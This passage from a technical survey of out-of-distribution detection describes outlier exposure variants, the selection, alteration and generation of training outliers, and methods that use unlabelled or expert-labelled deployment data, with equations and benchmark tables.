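| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The largest gain is on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, but it is not clear that preserving relations between classes produced it. Wan and colleagues got about half of the improvement, an FPR95 of 50.2%, when they used random soft labels as targets, which contain no information about resemblance. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, random soft labels were slightly worse than uniform ones. The choice of architecture made much more difference than the choice of target. With a wide residual network instead of a ResNet-18, the far-OOD FPR95 for CIFAR-100 was 36.3% with uniform targets and 35.0% with AOE.

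Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps little when the auxiliary outliers are unrelated to the ID classes, because the softened targets are then nearly uniform anyway. It takes little effort to try, however, since it adds one number to the training and nothing to the finished classifier.

### Learning subspaces for ID data and outliers

The losses described so far act on a network's outputs. RecOE, a method by Shen and colleagues, instead uses the network's features, the longer list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. RecOE learns two low-dimensional subspaces of the feature space, one that fits the features of ID data and another that fits those of auxiliary outliers.

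The idea comes from principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. The method first scales each feature vector $z$ to length 1 and subtracts the average for the subspace in question. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then $UU^\top z$ is the closest point to $z$ within it. The reconstruction error is the squared distance that remains:

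$$e(z;U) = \lVert z - UU^\top z\rVert^2$$

The detector's score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ID subspace. In a two-dimensional example that leaves out the averages, the ID subspace lies along the first axis and the outlier subspace along the second. The feature vector (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.36 in the ID subspace and 0.64 in the outlier subspace, so its score is 0.28. The vector (0.6, 0.8) scores −0.28.

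Training adjusts the network and both subspaces together, and adds three terms to the classification loss. The first reduces each group's error in its own subspace. The second penalises a group's error in the other group's subspace when that error is below a set margin, and the third discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. Training begins with half of the directions and adds the rest in stages, so that the most important ones can stabilise first.

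Shen and colleagues compared RecOE with other losses on outliers, using a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They also included Mahalanobis++, a distance-based score that needs no training on outliers and is used with ordinary networks.

| Method | How it uses outliers | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | Not at all | 19.6% | 49.5% |
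| Outlier exposure | Uniform predictions | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| GReg | Penalty on the gradient of the score | 12.7% | 64.1% |
| PFS | Separation relative to the classifier's weights | 9.0% | 60.2% |
| VPC | Separation relative to fixed geometric reference points | 15.1% | 56.5% |
| RecOE | Two learned subspaces | 4.4% | 36.3% |

The ImageNet results give reason for caution about outlier exposure in general. Plain outlier exposure and three of its revisions all did worse than Mahalanobis++, a distance score that uses no outliers. RecOE did better, especially on near-OOD inputs, where its FPR95 was 41.2%, compared with 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. On far-OOD inputs, Mahalanobis++ was still slightly ahead, with 27.9% against 31.5%.

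On CIFAR-10, removing the second loss raised the FPR95 from 4.4% to 29.2%, and removing the first raised it to 14.9%. Removing the third raised it only to 4.8%, so keeping the subspaces perpendicular matters little. The outlier subspace also adds little on ImageNet, where a version with only the ID subspace had an FPR95 of 38.2%, two points worse than the full method. Most of the advantage over outlier exposure thus seems to come from measuring how well the features fit the ID data.

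Developers can also leave the network unchanged and learn only the two subspaces. This took about a tenth of the training time on ImageNet and gave an FPR95 of 46.8%, still lower than that of any other method in the table.

RecOE had mixed results when Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. Compared with outlier exposure, it lowered the FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, but the AUROC also fell, from 85.8% to 80.8%. RecOE was better at the usual threshold but worse overall across thresholds, so its advantage in that experiment depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

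## Where the training outliers come from

The choice of auxiliary outliers largely determines which unfamiliar inputs a detector trained with outlier exposure will catch. Developers can collect varied images, select the most useful ones, alter them or generate new ones. Some experiments suggest that very few outliers may be enough.

### Realism, diversity and hardness

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues compared several sources of outliers. Noise was the easiest to obtain, but when they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier.

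Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the artificial outliers of Kimin Lee and colleagues, who had trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) alongside a classifier to produce images close to the classifier's decision boundary. In the 2018 paper's convention, the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 32.3% for an ordinary classifier, 37.3% with GAN images, and 11.8% after further training with real images. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%. Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier, while Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings. This put the GAN at a disadvantage but is closer to real use.

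Training outliers drawn from real images also need variety. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with some of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the AUPR, with outliers as the positive class. It was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. Random guessing would have given about 17%. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so adding classes normally adds images too, and this test alone can't show whether the gain came from more variety or more images.

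Other results suggest more clearly that the variety of the outliers matters. Using only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images barely worsened detection. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but they belong to only ten classes, and using them as outliers hardly improved detection by a CIFAR-100 classifier.

If the training outliers are too easy to recognise, the network can learn to tell them from ID data by superficial cues. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by processing the auxiliary text to look more like the ID text. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of noise.

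### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Most of the experiments on small images took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT had collected from the web. In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. According to The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), MIT then withdrew the dataset, apologised, and asked researchers to delete their copies. The labels were generated automatically, and MIT said the images were too small and too numerous for people to check reliably. Outlier exposure doesn't use the labels, but some of the images were offensive too.

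Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 images instead, in the code repository for *outlier exposure*. They removed images with divisive metadata and images of classes in CIFAR, Places and LSUN. Places and LSUN are collections of scenes that often serve as test outliers. The documentation in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages* says the subset is often used as auxiliary data. However, it is still part of the withdrawn collection. Other researchers switched to ImageNet images reduced to the same small size, but some papers still used the original dataset in 2023.

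Changing the source can have a large effect. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) both report results for plain outlier exposure with a DenseNet, a common image network, tested on the same six kinds of outlier. With Tiny Images as the source, *ATOM* reports an FPR95 of 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 49.2% on CIFAR-100. With reduced ImageNet images, *POEM* reports 9.7% and 19.5%. Other training details may explain part of the difference. But the FPR95 of Chen and colleagues' own method on CIFAR-100 also fell from 32.3% to 15.5% when they changed the source within their experiment.

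A different source of outliers may not be enough for full-size photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* reports that the inventors of outlier exposure could not get it to work on the thousand ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels, although it worked on Tiny ImageNet at 64 × 64. Shen and colleagues later also reported weak ImageNet results for plain outlier exposure.

### Selecting informative outliers

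Most images in a large random collection look nothing like the ID data. The network soon learns to recognise them as outliers, and they then have little effect on training. ATOM therefore looks for outliers that are still hard for the current network to recognise, a process called outlier mining.

ATOM's classifier has a reject class. Before each epoch, ATOM draws 400,000 images at random from the auxiliary set and sorts them by the probability that the network gives to the reject class, from lowest to highest. The network is most likely to mistake the images at the top of the list for ID data. ATOM skips a fraction q of the list from the top and trains on the next 100,000 images. With q = 0.125, for example, it skips the first 50,000.

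Skipping the hardest images can help because some of them probably show ID classes, and using those as outliers would train the classifier on wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 2.2% with q = 0, 1.7% with q = 0.125 and 5.4% with q = 0.75. For a classifier of house numbers, which rarely appear among the auxiliary images, q = 0 was best.

ATOM also includes adversarial training. For half of the outliers in each batch, it changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most lowers the reject probability, then trains the network to reject the altered image. This is meant to stop an attacker from disguising an outlier as ID data. Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10. In the table, "corrupted" means they tried 75 distortions of each outlier, such as different kinds of blur, and kept the one that the detector scored as most like ID data.

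| Training | FPR95, ordinary outliers | FPR95, corrupted | FPR95, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training only | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| Mining only | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% |
| ATOM (both) | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% |

Adversarial training is essential against attackers, while mining accounts for most of the gain on ordinary outliers. On CIFAR-100, with adversarial training in both versions, mining lowered the FPR95 on ordinary outliers from 51.5% to 32.3%. This comparison is a fairer measure of mining than one with plain outlier exposure, which has no reject class.

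POEM selects outliers near the boundary between ID data and outliers, but it takes into account that the network's estimate of this boundary is uncertain. It describes each image by the network's features $\phi(x)$ and fits a linear function $w^\top\phi(x)$ to them, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images. The boundary lies where the function is zero, so an image's boundary score is

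$$G(x) = -\,|w^\top \phi(x)|$$

Many different weights $w$ fit the data almost equally well. POEM uses Bayesian linear regression to get a normal distribution over the plausible weights, then draws one set at random, which is called Thompson sampling. Suppose two candidate outliers have the features (1, 2) and (1, −2). If the draw is $w$ = (2, 1), their boundary scores are −4 and 0, and POEM ranks the second higher. If the draw is (2, −1), it ranks the first higher. Over several epochs, POEM explores both regions until it has enough data to locate the boundary.

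Each epoch has the following steps:

1. Draw 400,000 auxiliary images and compute their boundary scores with the current weights.
2. Select the 50,000 images with the highest scores.
3. Train the network on them and the ID data, using the energy penalty of Liu and colleagues.
4. Update the distribution over weights with the new features and draw new weights for the next epoch.

Ming and colleagues compared POEM with other methods using the same network, auxiliary images and number of epochs. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 9.7% for outlier exposure, 4.6% for the energy penalty with random outliers and 2.5% for POEM. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 19.5%, 19.3% and 15.1%. The energy penalty with random outliers is the fair baseline because POEM uses the same loss. Compared with that baseline, choosing outliers with POEM lowered the FPR95 by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100.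 Training with POEM took about twice as long, 10.3 hours instead of 5.0. The extra time would not have helped random selection much, because tripling the number of random outliers lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 only from 19.25% to 19.19%.

These results also weaken the case for simple mining. ATOM without adversarial training had an FPR95 of 20.0% on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than outlier exposure with random images. Chen and colleagues found a large benefit with Tiny Images, but it did not appear with the ImageNet images.

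### Altering the outliers

Selection can't help if the collection contains nothing close to the ID data. This is a serious problem for classifiers with very similar classes, such as bird species, because the outliers they meet may be other species. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) built four tests of this problem in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, using datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Each test had between 90 and 200 known classes, with 12 to 55 others held back as outliers.

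At a TPR of 95%, existing detectors mostly caught over 80% of the easy outliers, which came from other datasets, such as cars shown to a bird classifier. The hard outliers came from held-back classes, and on three of the four datasets no detector caught even 30% of them. Training with random outliers helped with the easy outliers but did not reliably improve on MSP for the hard ones. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's features, the auxiliary images surrounded the easy outliers but missed much of the region occupied by the hard ones.

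Their method, MixOE, fills the gap by mixing an ID image with an auxiliary outlier. It either averages the pixels or pastes part of one image into the other. If the ID image has weight $a$ and label $y$, the target for the mixed image is

$$\tilde{y} = a\,y + (1-a)\,u$$

where $u$ is the uniform distribution over the K classes. With 200 classes and $a$ = 0.7, the target confidence is 0.7 + 0.3/200 ≈ 70%. The target has the same form as the ideal prediction under outlier exposure, with the mixing weight in place of $r(x)$, the probability that the input is ID. That substitution is an assumption. A picture that is 70% sparrow and 30% teapot isn't an unknown species of bird, and nothing guarantees that the network will treat the two alike.

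Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report improvements on all four datasets, especially for the held-back classes. It is also clearer here than in some other tests that these classes should count as OOD. A classifier for particular bird species should flag a new species, whereas one might reasonably want a classifier with a general "cat" class to recognise a leopard as a cat.

Another way to get closer to the boundary is to change the outliers themselves. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, call their method DivOE. For a fraction of the outliers in each batch, it looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that makes the outlier loss as large as possible:

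$$\max_{\delta}\; L_{\text{OE}}(x' + \delta)$$

DivOE changes a training outlier in several small steps to make the network more confident about it, keeping the altered image within a fixed distance of the original. It then trains the network to be unsure about the result. The procedure closely resembles ATOM's adversarial training, but it is meant to cover more kinds of natural outlier. Zhu and colleagues report that DivOE had a lower average FPR95 than their baselines on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including when they used fewer auxiliary outliers.

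### A theoretical argument for altering outliers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a more formal reason for this approach. They measure how far the auxiliary outliers are from the real ones by the Wasserstein distance $W$. This is the smallest average distance over which one has to move the probability of one distribution to turn it into the other. If the outlier loss changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance, moving the auxiliary outliers onto the real ones changes the average loss by at most $cW$. Therefore

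$$R_{\text{real}} \le R_{\text{aux}} + cW$$

where $R_{\text{real}}$ and $R_{\text{aux}}$ are the network's average losses on real and auxiliary outliers. With an auxiliary loss of 1.2, $c$ = 0.1 and $W$ = 8, the real loss is at most 2.0.

Their method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), trains on the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers. If $R_\rho$ is the loss on that distribution, then

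$$R_{\text{real}} \le R_\rho + c\,\max(W-\rho,\,0)$$

With $\rho$ = 5 in the example, the last term falls from 0.8 to 0.3. $R_\rho$ lies between 1.2 and 1.7, so the new limit lies between 1.5 and 2.0. For a given network, this limit is never worse than the old one, and it is better if the loss rises slowly as the outliers move. DAL trains the network to achieve this. But a large $\rho$ makes training harder and can leave the network with a higher loss overall.

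A known theorem reduces the search through all distributions, which would be impossible to do directly, to moving individual outliers. Each outlier moves to the point that maximizes its loss minus a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of distance moved. DAL finds this point with ten gradient steps, starting from a small random displacement. It raises $\gamma$ if the outliers move farther than $\rho$ on average and lowers it otherwise. It then trains the network on the displaced outliers.

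The argument gives a reason why distant outliers are less useful, but it gives no practical guarantee. Nobody knows $W$ for outliers that have not yet appeared, and the limit applies to the loss rather than the FPR. DAL also moves the network's features instead of the images, and the distances change as these features change during training.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on one network type, with Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers. The table shows the average FPR95 over five kinds of outlier. The last column shows results from a separate near-OOD test with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers.

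| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 43.1% | 29.4% |
| Energy penalty, random outliers | 3.5% | 36.3% | Not reported |
| ATOM | 2.8% | 37.8% | Not reported |
| POEM | 2.8% | 34.8% | 35.1% |
| DAL | 2.7% | 29.7% | 25.5% |

DAL and outlier exposure both use MSP here, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair. However, Wang and colleagues searched over many settings for DAL and used the recommended settings for the other methods. On CIFAR-10, the differences between ATOM, POEM and DAL are too small to matter.

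POEM's advantage over the energy penalty with random outliers shrinks to 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, and POEM does worse than plain outlier exposure on the near-OOD test. The near-OOD result may come from POEM's use of the energy score rather than its selection of outliers, since the energy score ideally ignores the uncertainty between classes that helps with near-OOD inputs.

### Generating outliers

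VOS, which Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no auxiliary images. It fits a normal distribution to the features of each ID class and samples points from the low-density regions of these distributions. The network learns to treat these points as outliers. Generating features is much easier than generating images, but the method depends on the features of each class being roughly normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this holds when there are many classes.

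In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, VOS had an FPR95 of 33.6% on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100. The energy score with an ordinary network did about as well or better, at 33.2% and 69.8%, which suggests that VOS adds little on these datasets. Outlier exposure did far better than both, but it used real auxiliary images, so its results don't show which method a developer without such images should choose.

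Diffusion models, which generate realistic images from text or similar inputs, can turn the sampled points into pictures. Dream-OOD, from Du and colleagues (2023), learns a feature space linked to the names of the ID classes, samples unusual points in it and uses a diffusion model to turn them into images. BOOD (2025) aims more directly at hard outliers. It starts from ID features close to the decision boundary and pushes them across it before generating the images. Both methods avoid collecting an auxiliary set, but the diffusion model was already trained on a vast number of real images. Comparing them with methods that use only ID data therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of a better sampling rule.

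Generated outliers are especially useful for object detectors, which have to find objects in a scene before they can classify them. Ordinary training treats every unlabelled object as background, so a detector may not draw a box around an unfamiliar animal on the road, and a method that scores each box would then miss the animal.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) address this by adding outliers to street photographs. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and obtained a list of 90. A diffusion model then painted these objects over cars and other known objects or onto empty road. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, corrected the bounding boxes and identified cases where the diffusion model had painted nothing or had replaced a car with another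 car. Finally, they trained a detector with one extra class for all the outliers.

They compared it with VOS and with an ordinary detector trained on the same street photographs. Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall and accounts for how well the boxes fit.

| Method | AP, RoadObstacle | Outliers found, RoadObstacle | AP, RoadAnomaly | Outliers found, RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
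| Ordinary detector | 11.3% | 25.5% | 2.4% | 60.9% |
| VOS | 1.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 39.8% |
| Synthetic outliers | 47.6% | 85.2% | 25.2% | 57.3% |

The ordinary detector found slightly more outliers on RoadAnomaly than the new method, but it produced 6,772 false detections, compared with 1,222. The improvement over VOS is large, but Ilyas and colleagues also used two models trained on much more data. Grounding DINO is a stronger baseline. It reached 48.5% on RoadObstacle and 22.7% on RoadAnomaly when given several text descriptions, and training it with synthetic outliers from the same street photographs raised these figures to 54.3% and 29.3%. Ilyas and colleagues didn't test real photographs of outliers pasted into the scenes, so the experiments don't show whether generated images are better than real ones.

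Twenty of the 90 objects also appeared in the test sets. Removing them lowered the AP on RoadObstacle from 48.7% to 47.2%, while removing 20 other objects lowered it to 48.3%. On another test with a different detector, removing the overlapping objects reduced performance slightly less than removing the others. The method therefore doesn't depend much on having seen the test objects. It doesn't need many outliers either, since a quarter of them gave an AP of 46.4% on RoadObstacle. The main drawback was slightly worse detection of known objects, especially bicycles, with an overall AP of 38.8% instead of 40.8%.

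### Few outliers, or none

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that a detector may not need a large outlier set. They studied anomaly detection with a single known class, where a model might learn only what airplanes look like and then have to flag every other object. An ordinary two-class classifier, trained to separate the known class from random web images, reached an average AUROC of 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes. The best earlier method without outliers had reached 91.6%, and the classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat it.

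With fewer than about 32 outliers, hypersphere classification worked better than an ordinary classifier on ImageNet. It trains the network to place the known class close to a central point and outliers away from it. If $d$ is an image's distance from the centre, the loss is $d^2$ for a known image and $-\log(1-e^{-d^2})$ for an outlier. An outlier's loss falls from 2.35 at $d^2 = 0.1$ to 0.05 at $d^2 = 3$. Because known images are pulled towards the centre, the network can learn something about what is normal even without outliers. An ordinary classifier learns only a dividing line, which a few unrepresentative outliers can put in the wrong place.

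Training with a single outlier could give an AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes. But Liznerski and colleagues found that outlier by searching for the one with the best test result, which a developer could not do in practice. With the worst single outlier, the ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 26.3%, far below chance. The worst outliers often had similar colours to the known class, so hard outliers may be a poor choice when very few outliers are used.

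It is also possible to use no outliers at all. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to measure how well a text matches an image. Liznerski and colleagues compared each image with two texts, "a photo of a" followed by the name of the known class, and "a photo of something". If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two similarities, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{e^{100 s_1}}{e^{100 s_1} + e^{100 s_2}}$$

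Similarities of 0.28 and 0.22 give a score of 99.8%, and 0.22 and 0.24 give 12%. The second text replaces an outlier set. The table shows CLIP's AUROC without further training and after training with known images and outliers.

| Known classes from | CLIP alone | CLIP trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet (30 classes) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Bird species | 97.1% | 97.5% |
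| Textures | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 59.0% | 96.0% |

The result depends on what CLIP learned in training. CLIP can already recognise birds and everyday objects. It uses no new outliers, but its training data probably included many of the things that count as outliers in these tests. An outlier set is still very useful for handwritten digits, which CLIP has not learned in the same way.

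The finding about small outlier sets also has limits. The models needed more outliers to do well when Liznerski and colleagues treated all but one of the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classes as known, a setup closer to the usual OOD task, in which the ID data cover many classes. Random photographs also did little to help find subtle defects in manufactured objects such as screws. Even with the full outlier set, hypersphere classification reached only about 70% on this task, compared with about 99% for the best specialised method.

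## Retraining on deployment data that people have labelled

Wild data are the inputs that a classifier receives in use. They are appealing as training outliers because they come from the distribution that the detector will be used on and take almost no effort to collect. But they are unlabelled, and most are usually ID. Some methods train on the unlabelled mixture, while others have people label a small part of it.

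### What wild data contain

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe wild data as a mixture of three distributions:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of inputs under covariate shift and $\pi_s$ is the share from new classes. Their example is a driving system trained only in sunny weather, which should recognise a car in the snow but flag a deer. They use the term OOD more broadly than usual, to cover both inputs.

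Plain outlier exposure handles this mixture badly. Suppose the auxiliary set is wild data with 90% ID inputs and 10% semantic outliers, with λ = 0.5 and ten classes. The ideal MSP for a clear ID image that resembles no outlier falls from 1.00 to 0.72, because similar images also appear among the supposed outliers. Where real outliers are ten times as dense as ID data, the ideal MSP rises from 0.25 to 0.56. The ID image still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.75 to 0.16, so a real network's errors can more easily reverse the ranking.

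The effect is worse on covariate-shifted inputs, which occur in the wild data but not in the labelled ID data. The loss therefore treats them purely as outliers and pushes their predictions towards uniform. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classifies 75% of photographs with added noise. Outlier exposure on wild data that included such photographs lowered this to between 36% and 47%, depending on which outliers the data also contained.

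### WOODS: learning from the mixture without labels

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, developed a method called WOODS that allows for ID inputs in the wild data. They assumed no covariate shift, so a share π of the wild data are semantic outliers and the rest are ID. Since nobody knows which inputs are the outliers, WOODS trains the detector to accept as few wild inputs as possible, whatever they are, within two limits:

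$$\min_\theta\; P_{\text{wild}}\big(S_\theta(x)\ge 0\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{in}}\big(S_\theta(x)<0\big)\le\alpha, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[L_\theta(x,y)\big]\le b$$

$S_\theta$ is the energy score of a network with weights θ, and the threshold is zero. The two limits keep the false-alarm rate on labelled ID data at or below α and the classification loss $L_\theta$ at or below $b$.

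This works because the share of wild inputs that the detector accepts is

$$(1-\pi)\,\text{TPR} + \pi\,\text{FPR}$$

Suppose π is 0.1 and the TPR is 95%. The detector accepts 91.5% of wild inputs if the FPR is 60%, and 86.5% if the FPR is 10%. The limit on false alarms prevents the detector from reducing this share to 0% by rejecting everything. Because it can reject only a few ID inputs, most of any further reduction has to come from rejecting outliers.

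Rare outliers make FPR harder to estimate. An error of one percentage point in the measured share of accepted inputs corresponds to an error of ten points in FPR when π = 0.1, and a hundred when π = 0.01. The error term in the guarantee that Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove also grows in proportion to 1/π.

Gradient descent can't optimise a yes-or-no decision, so WOODS replaces each one with a sigmoid, a smooth curve between 0 and 1. It enforces the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method. If the network exceeds a limit by $u$, the training loss gains a penalty of $vu + \tfrac{\beta}{2}u^2$. After each epoch, WOODS raises $v$ if the network still exceeds the limit, and multiplies β by a constant if the excess is above a set tolerance. WOODS therefore adjusts the penalties during training, whereas the developer has to choose λ for outlier exposure. The control is loose, however, because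 Katz-Samuels and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.05, the same value as α.

One test of WOODS used 25,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images and put the other 25,000 training images in the wild data, where outliers made up 10% of the mixture. Across five outlier datasets, the average FPR95 was 11.5% for WOODS, 18.9% for outlier exposure on the same wild data, and 59.6% for the best method without wild data. WOODS also classified ID images more accurately than outlier exposure did (74.8% against 71.7%), though the original network was slightly more accurate, at 76.0%.

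In these tests, the wild outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers. WOODS had an FPR95 of 0.5% on house numbers when the wild outliers were also house numbers, but 71.7% when they were random web images. The table shows the average FPR95 over the five datasets with random web images as the wild outliers.

| Share of outliers in the wild data | Outlier exposure | WOODS |
|---|---|---|
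| 5% | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| 10% | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 46.6% |

WOODS helps most when outliers are rare and has no advantage when the training set contains only outliers. This supports the explanation that it helps because it accounts for ID inputs in the mixture. Wild data are also much less useful for detecting kinds of outlier that they don't contain.

Later work often uses the easier test. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) adopts the same design, with house numbers in both the wild and the test data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* calls the use of unlabelled wild data the most realistic assumption among its methods, but it assembled its own mixture from held-out plant images and the training part of ImageNet-O, a standard outlier set. Katz-Samuels and colleagues used known outliers in their validation data, so WOODS isn't entirely free of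 labels in practice.

### SCONE: keeping inputs under covariate shift

WOODS is trained to reject as many wild inputs as it can, so it places the boundary as close to the ID data as the limits allow. Covariate-shifted inputs then fall on the wrong side. Bai, Canal and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, using wild data that contained distorted digits and pictures of clothing. A network trained with WOODS classified 97.9% of ordinary digits correctly but only 88.1% of distorted ones.

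Their method, SCONE, changes one constraint in WOODS, requiring most ID inputs to have an energy score above a positive margin instead of above zero. Raising the scores of ID inputs also tends to raise the scores of similar inputs, such as distorted versions of the same objects. Accuracy on the distorted digits rose to 96.5%.

A case with two classes shows how a margin can protect the classification. Let the logits be $h/2$ and $-h/2$, so that $h$ is the first class's lead. The energy score is then

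$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log\!\big(e^{h/2}+e^{-h/2}\big)$$

A score of 3 requires one class to lead by about 6, so the network still predicts the same class if a distortion changes the lead by less than that. The theory behind SCONE assumes that each shifted input lies close to an ID input of the same class in the network's feature space, and that the lead can't change quickly between the two. These assumptions are reasonable for mild noise but less so for a car almost covered by snow.

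SCONE classifies shifted inputs more accurately but misses more outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, noisy photographs as the shifted inputs and house numbers as the outliers, SCONE raised accuracy on the noisy photographs from 52.8% to 84.7%, but it also raised the FPR95 from 2.1% to 10.9%. Without labels, training provides no direct evidence of whether an unusual wild input is a distorted car or something new, so a network that accepts more shifted inputs may also accept more outliers.

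### How AHA chooses what to label

In AHA (Adaptive Human-Assisted OOD learning), an expert labels a limited number of wild inputs, either giving each one a known class or marking that none fits. A noisy photograph of a car should be labelled "car". The expert doesn't have to say whether the photograph is in-distribution or covariate-shifted, which would require knowing what the training images looked like.

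AHA spends its labels where the current detector is most uncertain. It looks for the score at which semantic outliers and inputs from known classes are equally dense in the wild data. If "known" includes both ID and covariate-shifted inputs, the threshold is

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_\tau \Big[P_{\text{wild}}\big(S(x)\ge\tau,\ \text{known}\big) - P_{\text{wild}}\big(S(x)\ge\tau,\ \text{outlier}\big)\Big]$$

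Lowering the threshold accepts more known inputs, which raise the difference, and more outliers, which lower it. The difference peaks where both are accepted at the same rate, so their densities are equal there.

With a labelled sample, one can find the peak by counting. Arrange the inputs from the highest score to the lowest, then add 1 for each known input and subtract 1 for each outlier:

| Score | 9.1 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
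|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert label | known | known | known | outlier | known | known | outlier | outlier | known | outlier |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The count peaks at 4, so the threshold is 6.0. A detector with this threshold would make two mistakes, accepting the outlier at 7.2 and rejecting the known input at 3.8. No other threshold makes fewer mistakes on these ten inputs, because the number of mistakes equals the number of known inputs (six) minus the count.

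This rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and its result depends on how common outliers are. It would therefore often be a poor choice of threshold for deployment, but AHA uses it only to decide what to label. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the procedure is:

1. Score all wild inputs with a detector trained on ID data, and start with an interval that contains every score.
2. Pick a random unlabelled input from the interval and ask the expert to label it.
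3. Update the count and shrink the interval towards the scores where the count is highest. Repeat until the expert has given 500 labels.
4. Set the threshold at the peak of the count, and have the expert label the 250 nearest unlabelled inputs on each side.

The search in steps 2 and 3 is a noisy binary search. An ordinary binary search would halve the interval after every label, but near the threshold the two labels are close to equally likely, so a single label could easily send the search in the wrong direction. AHA therefore shrinks the interval gradually. With 50,000 wild inputs and 500 labels, each label removes only about 2% of the remaining inputs.

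Bai, Zhang and Nowak compared this procedure with simpler rules, using 500 labels and wild data that was 30% texture images. All the rules ranked the inputs by energy score. "Most outlier-like" means labelling the inputs with the lowest scores, and "near the usual threshold" means labelling those closest to the threshold that gives a TPR of 95%. The last row shows what AHA would select if every label were available in advance.

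| Rule | ID | Noisy | Outliers | Accuracy on noisy photographs | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most outlier-like | 0 | 87 | 413 | 85.4% | 8.5% |
| Near the usual threshold | 67 | 263 | 170 | 87.6% | 9.5% |
| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 88.8% | 4.7% |
| AHA with perfect knowledge | 14 | 237 | 249 | 88.9% | 4.8% |

The search uses half the labelling budget, but the results are almost as good as with perfect knowledge, partly because the labels it collects are also useful for training. Labelling only the most outlier-like inputs gives the classifier few noisy photographs to learn from and gives the detector many outliers that were already easy to recognise.

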